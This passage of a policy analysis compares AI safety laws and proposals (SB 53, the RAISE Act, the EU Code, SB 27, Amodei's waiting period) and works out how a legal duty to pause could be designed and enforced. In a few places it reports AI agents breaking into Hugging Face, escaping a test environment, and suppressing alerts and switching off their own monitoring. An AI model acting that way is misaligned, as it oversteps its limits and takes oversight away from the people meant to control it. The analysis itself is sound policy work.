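| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
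| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who handle the risk of critical incidents | No provision of its own | The EU's general whistleblower law |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
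| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

### Who has to comply

Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach the American limit of 10²⁶. Later rounds of training count towards the total, so a company cannot stay under the limit by splitting the work into stages. The same chips would pass the European limit in 12 days. The AI Act presumes that a model above that limit poses "systemic risk", its term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also classify models below the limit as posing systemic risk.

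California and New York impose their main duties only on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents, publish basic facts about new models and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risks. But the fines in the table apply only to large developers, so a start-up with $400 million in revenue could fail to report a serious incident without risking a fine.

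Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition covers much smaller disasters than those OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses on.

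### How a promise becomes binding

The central rule of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is that a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company.

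The law does not set the thresholds or require a particular response when a model crosses one. A developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. Suppose one company writes that it will stop training any model that fails a certain test, and another writes that it will consider appropriate measures. If both companies' models fail and both keep training them, only the first company has broken the law.

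For the first company, this is still a big change from the law described in the previous section. Breaking the promise is itself a violation, so the attorney general does not have to show that the company misled its customers, that anyone relied on the promise, or that anyone lost money. SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

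The fine is small for companies of this size. Outside experts estimate that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in was worth at least four times the maximum fine for one violation. SB 53 does not define how to count violations, so the attorney general could perhaps seek a separate fine for each model or each broken commitment. Even then, a company that expected a new model to earn billions of dollars would have little financial reason to hold it back.

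### How a company can weaken its framework

A developer may change its framework at any time, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification, and no agency can reject it as inadequate.

A company can therefore avoid breaking a promise by deleting it first. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before applying it to Claude Opus 4. SB 53 would have allowed this, and apparently would have let Anthropic explain the change after the model was on sale. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, which SB 53 would also have allowed as long as the company gave its reasons.

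The rule makes some ways of backing away from a pledge illegal. A company that ignores its framework and edits it afterwards has still violated the version that applied at the time, and one that gives a false reason for a change risks a fine for misleading the public. Companies must also publish their changes, so researchers such as Zhu can track them.

California accepted this weakness to keep the law flexible. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. Anthropic's old promise to pause is a fair example of the risk of acting too early. If the law had made that promise binding, the company might have had to stop for years because it lacked the required safeguards. People who think safety requires such a pause will see this as an argument for a stricter law.

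According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, earlier drafts of the law would have let the attorney general update its definitions, such as who counts as a frontier developer. The final version leaves updates to the legislature, on the advice of the state's Department of Technology. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

### What the state gets to know

California's law requires a company to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The European Code requires signatories to report a theft of weights within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

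The definition also left out the best-known incident so far, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state considered the break-in below SB 53's reporting threshold. The agents had not injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 requires a developer to report a model that uses deception to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Boone reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. That resembles the legal definition, although it is debatable whether the agents were deceptive or the risk was high enough. The public may never learn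 whether OpenAI reported it, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. This requirement is an important addition to the voluntary pledges, many of which focus on release. But the state receives only the summary, and the law does not give it the right to test the model.

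Employees could tell the state what the summaries leave out. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report a violation or a serious danger, but only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed the group of protected employees. California's older whistleblower law still protects engineers outside that group who report illegal conduct. It may not protect an engineer who reports something dangerous but legal, such as a company continuing to train a model after deleting its promise to stop.

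### What New York and Illinois add

New York's law started out quite different from California's, but the final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies much of California's SB 53 word for word, including the rule that a company may change its framework if it explains the change within 30 days.

Most of the differences make New York's version a little stricter. A company must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. It must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, counted from when it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and charge the large developers for its costs. The office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York may be able to fill some gaps without passing another law.

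From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with this office. The statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office cannot refuse a company on the grounds that its models are dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

New York's law has no section on whistleblowers, but the state's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In that respect, an engineer in New York may be better protected than one in California.

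Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modelled on the Californian and New York laws. The Illinois act also requires yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026), while California and New York require companies only to describe how they use outside assessors. An auditor could catch a company that was ignoring its framework, but under a law of this kind the company would still decide what the framework required.

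### Europe's rule on unacceptable risk

The European Code of Practice comes closest to a legal pause pledge. A company that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable or likely to become so soon, the company must deal with them first. Depending on the risk, it must add safeguards or hold back or withdraw the model, and then assess the risks again.

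The Code applies this rule to development as well as release, unlike many companies' own frameworks. Every signatory must also consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A company cannot drop one of these from its list, as OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025.

But the company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, normally as levels of dangerous ability with a safety margin, and applies them to its own model. The Code does not set a maximum probability of disaster, so Siméon Campos's objection to the first frameworks applies here too. However, the company must now justify its judgement to a regulator, the AI Office. Before releasing a model, it must submit a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion. In most cases it must also have outside evaluators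 test the model.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission cannot fine a signatory merely for departing from the Code. It would have to show a breach of the Act, which requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention pausing.

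The public also sees less under the Code than in California. A signatory gives its full framework to the AI Office and publishes a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. This may explain why Mistral, which signed the Code, had not published a full framework when the Future of Life Institute graded the company in July 2026.

### Can any of these laws make a developer stop?

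California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let the states fine a company for breaking a promise to stop, but only if the company made that promise in its safety framework. Fines are the only remedy in either law for violating a framework, and neither law lets an official order a halt.

California might be able to get a court order under its Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge order a business to end an unlawful practice. SB 53 leaves the remedies in other laws intact, so the attorney general could argue that violating a framework is an unlawful practice and ask a judge to make the company keep its promise to halt. This argument is untested, and a company could defeat it by removing the promise from its framework in time.

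The European Commission has stronger powers. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

The AI Office can also hold talks with a company before ordering anything. If the company offers to take certain measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. For instance, a lab could offer to keep a model off the market until it had improved its safeguards. This is the most direct way in these laws to turn a voluntary pledge into a legal duty, and the company cannot rewrite the pledge later, as it can under SB 53.

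These powers are much weaker against training. The Commission's list of measures concerns a model's place on the market, and the Act generally exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. A developer that trains a model in California and uses it only for its own research could argue that the Commission has no authority over that model. The Commission could reply that the Code expects companies to manage risks from the start of development, but a court would then have to settle a difficult question. In practice, Europe influences training mainly through the threat that a company might be unable to sell the resulting model there.

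### The duties that lawmakers dropped

Two earlier bills would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. California's legislature passed the first, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train.

SB 1047 required a developer, before it began training a model, to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and describe the conditions under which it would do so. A full shutdown included stopping the training. After training, the developer could not release the model, or use it for anything except training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially help cause mass casualties or a similar disaster. The bill also required a yearly outside audit and let the attorney general ask a court for an order against a company that broke the rules.

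Fines under SB 1047 could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would be $100 million and $300 million. SB 1047 was more lenient than its successor, SB 53, in one respect, because it generally allowed these fines only if a violation had done harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 allows a fine for a broken promise even if nobody was hurt.

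Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and called for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then set up the expert group whose report shaped SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. The newer law requires less but still applies only to the largest models, so it did not answer his objection about smaller ones. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53 as well.

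New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, it also required companies to adopt safety protocols before release, give them to the authorities and review them every year.

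Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole article and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that it also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size: $1 million instead of $10 million for a first violation, and $3 million instead of $30 million after that.

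The bans that did not become law would have let a court overrule a company's judgement that its model was safe to release. Neither state's current law does. The companies complain that "unreasonable risk" is vague, and they are partly right, because nobody can yet measure the risk well. But courts apply similar standards to other dangerous products, and the terms in the companies' own frameworks are no more precise.

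Even these bills would not have required a company to stop training a dangerous model. Their bans did not cover training, so they would not have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The bills' reporting rules might have made more difference. Both gave developers 72 hours to report a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this clearly raised the risk of critical harm. An official report would have added little about the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI announced within a day of discovering it, but could have added much more about the incidents OpenAI did not announce.

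Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower one had been a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that California had fined anyone under SB 53. The best-known accusation is the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. The dispute depends on the meaning of a few words that OpenAI wrote itself, which shows how hard the law may be to enforce. Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed frameworks should be among the questions that California still has to settle.

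California used older laws to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The attorney general had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told the public about only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it admitted to investigators. According to the attorney general's complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

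The choice of laws makes sense because the Unfair Competition Law lets a court order changes at the company, and its fines can add up. At $2,500 per violation, the state would need to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match a single maximum fine under SB 53, and a claim about misleading the public could involve far more. But a win for the state would be better evidence of how far general consumer law reaches than of whether SB 53 can hold a company to its safety framework.

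The European Commission started using its powers soon after they took effect. On 24 August its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

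After further reports about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. There is no public sign that it has ordered a recall or fined a frontier developer under the Act.

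The Commission may lack the staff to use these powers often. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission also depends on companies to learn what has gone wrong. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

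### Separate frameworks for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the frameworks for their legal duties separate from their voluntary policies. Anthropic published its legal framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published its own in May 2026.

The law has widened some of the companies' commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes them, and Anthropic's framework for complying with the law covers them.

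The separation also lets a company keep its most demanding promises out of the document the state can enforce. Anthropic's voluntary policy contains its two remaining promises to delay a model, and OpenAI's contains its pledge to halt development of a model with Critical abilities. A company that broke one of these promises would probably argue that SB 53 requires it to follow only its legal framework.

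The attorney general would have two replies. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and both voluntary policies seem to fit that description. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever the statement appears. A company that advertised a promise to halt while secretly ignoring it could therefore be fined even if the promise was missing from the framework SB 53 requires.

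## What would a legal duty to stop or slow down look like?

A law could forbid a company from releasing a dangerous model, using it for research, or training it at all. The most detailed American proposals mainly restrict release and research use. None of them would automatically stop the training of a model that failed a safety test, although Dario Amodei's latest proposal would let the government order a stop.

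### The choices a law must make

A legislature has to decide what triggers the duty, what a company must then stop doing, who makes the decision and when the restriction ends.

| Design | Trigger | What it restricts | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing (Anthropic, June 2026) | Computing power, then a finding of unacceptable risk | Release | The government, using outside testers' results | When the government accepts the risk |
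| Waiting period (Amodei, November 2026) | A new model with significantly greater abilities | Using the model to improve later ones | The legislature; an agency can lengthen the wait | After 60 to 90 days at first |
| California's SB 27 (December 2026) | Research spending and computing power | The share of computing power used for research, and the use of new models in research | The legislature; a state office can add limits | For each new model, after a set period; the cap applies all the time |
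| Licence to train | A plan to train a model above a set size | Training | An agency | When the agency grants the licence |
| Ban | The kind of system | Development | The legislature | On a set date, or when the legislature lifts it |

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply, because a company knows roughly how much a training run will need before it starts. But developers keep getting more ability out of the same computing power, so models below a fixed limit become more capable every year. A trigger based on tested ability follows the danger more closely, but tests can miss abilities. A trigger based on research spending would single out the richest companies, which may not have the most dangerous models. An incident is harder to dispute, but it triggers the duty only after a model has done something it shouldn't have.

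Lawmakers also need to decide whether to slow progress or keep a particular model from doing harm. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous AI abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research can continue while a large training run waits, so a law meant to slow progress has to limit research too. A law meant to stop a model from escaping during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July, has to limit how the company trains and tests that model.

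A fixed rule, such as a 60-day wait, leaves officials little room for favouritism, but it treats safe and dangerous models alike. An official who judges each model can tell them apart if the evidence is good enough, but can also make mistakes or give in to pressure. Both approaches need an inspector who can see the company's computing records.

### Outside testing and the power to block a release

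In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law that would let the government keep a dangerous model off the market. Amodei compared it to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic had previously supported laws that mainly required companies to disclose information, because it thought stricter rules might miss the most important risks. Amodei wrote that the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview had since shown that the risks were real.

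Under the proposal, an outside tester would examine every model above a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tester found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. It could use this power only for those four risks, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. Companies would also have to protect their models' weights and report safety incidents promptly.

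This would correct the main weakness of the pledges, which let a company judge its own model. But the June proposal restricts deployment. Unless lawmakers defined deployment to include use inside the company, a lab could build its next model with the help of one it was not allowed to sell.

In November, Amodei went further and proposed that companies be required to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and that the government be able to block either activity. He also wanted the law to require outside evaluators inside every frontier company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports two further conditions: a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and a company that follows it should still be liable for harm it carelessly causes.

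The government would then have to decide which risks are unacceptable, with no better science than the companies have. Lifland thinks disputes over these decisions are unavoidable, but he prefers them to letting companies weigh the risks of their own work. Private testers could make the problem worse. If companies chose and paid them, testers who passed more models would win more business, so the government would need to assign the testers or inspect them closely.

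The proposal would do little to hinder safety research, because a lab could still study a model it cannot release. The effect on smaller firms depends on the computing threshold. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The objection has some basis, since a newcomer has less revenue to pay for the same tests, but the rule would also apply to Anthropic's best models.

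### A waiting period before the next model

Under Amodei's proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. An agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. The rule is aimed at what he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, with no human intervention or understanding. He does not want to ban the smaller jobs AI companies have used models to do for years, such as writing code to filter training data. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a shorter version of the same rule.

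A 60-day wait sets a lab back by less than 60 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast. In a wait of *L* days, the lab does work that would have taken *L*/*s* days with the new model, so it loses *L* − *L*/*s* days. With a 60-day wait, the lab loses 60 − 40 = 20 days if the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, and 45 days if it would make research four times as fast. The rule therefore has the most effect when each model is much better at research than the last, which is the case that worries Amodei.

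These losses add up over successive models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, so their similarity adds little confidence. If they are roughly right, the wait alone would provide much less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

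A lab could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to make any one version "significantly" more capable. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small steps would add up. The lab would file a fingerprint of a version's exact weights with an auditor, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. In an emergency, the auditor could let the lab use one version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

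annawang would let a lab continue training during the wait. If the wait blocked training too, labs would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and models could become much more capable as soon as training resumed.

A fixed wait could easily become a formality, because a lab could leave a model untested for 60 days and start using it on day 61. annawang's version requires the lab to spend the time on testing. The wait starts at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving large groups of agents, take longer to find. But a model that failed every test could still go into use when the wait ended, unless the law also required it to pass or let an agency extend the wait.

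### California's SB 27

California state senator Josh Becker introduced Senate Bill 27 (SB 27), the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists Attorney General Rob Bonta, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. The bill has not yet had a vote. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White (2026) in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

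Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they also found many faults in it. It would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months, counting computing power and staff pay, and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. From 1 April 2027, these companies would face two limits:

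- a cap on the share of their computing power that they could use for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents
- a lag after the last change to a frontier model's weights, during which a company could train the model, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security, but not use it to automate or improve frontier research

The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the lag blank, and its effect depends heavily on them. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested minimum shares for customers and safety research that would leave at most 5% for everything else. They also suggested a nine-month lag, at least three times as long as the wait Amodei proposed, but legislators could choose much weaker numbers for both.

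A cap on the share of computing power that a lab can use for research does not limit the total, because the lab can buy more chips. Under a 30% cap, a lab with 100,000 chips could use 30,000 for research. If it bought another 100,000 to serve customers, it could use 60,000. The cap would still keep research below what the lab might otherwise have done, but the state would need to lower the percentage to stop research from growing.

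From July 2027, the California bill would let the Governor's Office of Emergency Services further limit the pace of progress or require that a minimum share of computing power go to safety. Data Governance Signal reports that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, thinks the office might even be able to set an absolute limit on how capable models may become.

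The biggest loophole is the exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think a newly trained model below this limit can probably already outperform the older, larger models that labs could use after a lag of several months. A lab could use such models for research without waiting, and perhaps avoid the cap as well. It could also shift its spending towards smaller models to stay below $1 billion. Because the bill lets each company choose how to measure its computing power, a lab could pick the method that gives the lowest figure for research.

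The bill would exempt small firms, which would create another loophole. A start-up could use a large lab's newest model for AI research without a lag, and the computing power would not count towards the lab's cap. The lab might then obtain the results.

SB 27 would allow safety research to continue during the lag, but a lab might label other research as safety work, since much of the same knowledge is useful for both. Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that companies be required to publish their safety research. A lab would then gain less from mislabeling, because rivals could copy anything valuable.

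The bill would require companies to publish monthly reports on their models' abilities, their use of computing power, and employees' views on how much AI speeds up their work. But it would not require independent verification until October 2028, 18 months after the cap began. Lifland and his co-authors each think AI will more likely than not match the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027. If that happens, verification would come too late.

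A company that broke the rules would face a fine of up to $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, per violation per day. The bill also leaves the percentage blank. At $1 million a day, breaking one rule for a year would cost up to $365 million, which a leading lab might be willing to pay. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to comply, which may be the stronger threat. Lifland and colleagues think the bill could, quite optimistically, gain a year or so.

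### The companion bill, AB 1

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on the same day. It would strengthen SB 53 without setting a pace for research. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. Mowshowitz adds that the bill would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP.

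The bill would require developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research to accept outside evaluators assigned by the state. That would address one criticism of Anthropic's arrangement, that the company chooses its own evaluators. The bill would also widen the definition of a reportable incident to cover last summer's losses of control. Companies would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident, possibly including an order to stop the activity that caused it.

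### One failed test under three laws

Suppose a lab that spends $3 billion a year on frontier research starts training a model on 1 May 2027. It plans to finish on 30 July, use the model in its own research the next day, and release it on 1 September. Training will take more than 10²⁵ FLOP. On 15 June, a test shows that the unfinished model can break out of a secure environment. In this example, each proposal is in force and SB 27's lag is 60 days, the shorter of Amodei's two figures.

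| Date | Anthropic's June proposal | Amodei's waiting period | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June: the model fails a test | Training can continue | Training can continue | Training can continue within the cap |
| 31 July: planned use in research | The lab can go ahead unless "deployment" includes internal use | The lab must wait until 28 September | The lab must wait until 28 September |
| 1 September: planned release | The government can block it | The lab can go ahead | The lab can go ahead |

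All three rules would let the lab finish training the model. The wait and the lag would set the same dates for a model that had passed the test. Only Anthropic's June proposal would treat a dangerous model differently, and it might not do so until the planned release, 11 weeks after the failed test.

Officials could act sooner with broader powers. Under Amodei's November principles, the government could block the rest of the training run or the model's internal use. Under SB 27, the emergency office could add limits from July, once it had made its findings. AB 1 would require a risk assessment before the lab used the model on 31 July.

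SB 27 could also discourage the lab from fixing the fault. If the lab retrained the model until 15 August, the 60 days would start again and end on 14 October, 16 days later than before. A lab in a hurry might add a filter instead, because a filter does not change the model's weights and so would not restart the 60 days. But without the restart, a lab could wait 60 days with a weak version and then make it much stronger just before using it.

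### A licence to train

If officials have only the power to block training, a lab can continue until they object, whereas a licensing law would stop it from starting to train until an official agreed. Any delay by the agency would then delay the lab. New York's registration rule is not a licence in this sense, because the state cannot refuse registration on the grounds that a company's models are dangerous.

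Michael Parekh, a technology commentator, argues that Amodei's November principles come close to a licence to train. In September, Amodei had suggested two ways to control the pace of frontier AI development: limit the computing power used for research, or block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. He now prefers the second, with a qualified agency in charge, because it rewards companies for making their models safer. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for shared limits on AI's abilities that would rise only as safeguards proved effective. Parekh points out that Altman and Brockman did not give the government a role in enforcing these limits.

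Lifland prefers a cap on computing power for now. In August, he and his colleagues thought the ideal rule would limit the risk itself, with independent assessors checking that each company stayed below, for example, a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month. That monthly risk amounts to about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²), so even that limit is hardly cautious. Nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%. Lifland and his colleagues also warn that a malicious or incompetent government could more easily misuse a rule based on such subjective judgements.

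Amodei has the better argument about incentives, because a cap on computing power gives a company no reward for making a model safer. But rewarding safety works only if the agency can tell whether a model is safer. Until it can, a crude cap may be more reliable.

A licensing agency would face an even harder measurement problem, because it would have to decide before there was a model to test. It could consider the lab's security, testing plans and previous model. It could also license training in stages, requiring the lab to pass new tests before each large increase in computing power. In the example above, the failed test in June could then end the lab's permission to continue.

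Licensing could hurt smaller firms more than the other designs would. An established lab could keep selling its existing models while it waited for a licence, but a newcomer might have nothing to sell. Exempting small training runs would help, but would become riskier as better algorithms let small runs produce more capable models. A lab might try to avoid needing a licence by splitting a large run between subsidiaries or moving it abroad, so the law would have to count related runs together and cover models trained elsewhere.

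### A ban

US senator Bernie Sanders proposes a ban on the most advanced systems. California's legislators are considering a narrower restriction. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that the bills introduced on 7 December included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Mowshowitz describes one of that day's bills, SB 11, as an outright moratorium.

A ban does not require officials to judge whether each model is safe, but the legislature must define what it is banning. A ban on using AI to improve AI could cover the data filtering that companies have done with AI for years, unless the law drew a line short of full automation. A limit on computing power would eventually allow smaller models that are just as capable as the banned ones. If the law limited capability instead, a lab might not know it had broken the law until it had trained the model.

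A ban would also do the most harm to safety research. Researchers could keep studying existing models, but not dangers that appear only in stronger ones. Amodei used a similar argument to explain why he thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little.

Lifland thinks the benefit would outweigh the drawbacks. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume research, but as slowly as they could without losing the race.

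Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, and thinks that making the risk very low would require many years of slowdown. Testing and short waits might be enough if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, a temporary ban could expire long before the safety work was done.

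## Which policy tools would give companies a reason to comply?

A company has a financial reason to stop if the penalty for continuing, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds the cost of stopping. Fines under current American law are far too small for that. Liability, insurance and audits can make a company more careful day to day, but a halt requires someone with the power to order it and a punishment that executives cannot treat as a business expense.

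### What a 30-day delay costs

Suppose a lab has $50 billion in yearly revenue, and a 30-day delay would cut its revenue for those 30 days by a tenth. It normally earns about $4.11 billion in that time, so the delay would cost it about $411 million, or $13.7 million a day. The table shows how likely the lab must be to pay each penalty before delaying becomes the cheaper choice.

| Penalty for ignoring the delay | Total over 30 days | Chance of paying at which delay becomes cheaper |
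|---|---|---|
| $1 million once | $1 million | None is high enough |
| $1 million a day | $30 million | None is high enough |
| $10 million a day | $300 million | None is high enough |
| 3% of yearly turnover | $1.5 billion | 27% |
| 10% of yearly turnover | $5 billion | 8% |

California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is about a quarter of 1% of the loss, so the lab would gain by breaking the rule even if it were certain to pay. A fine of 3% of turnover, as in Europe, would deter the lab if it put the chance of paying above about one in four.

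A single fine deters less as the delay gets longer. After 110 days, the delay would cost this lab more than the full $1.5 billion. A daily fine grows with the delay, but it would have to exceed $13.7 million a day if the lab were certain to pay, and $137 million a day if the lab had a one-in-ten chance of having to pay.

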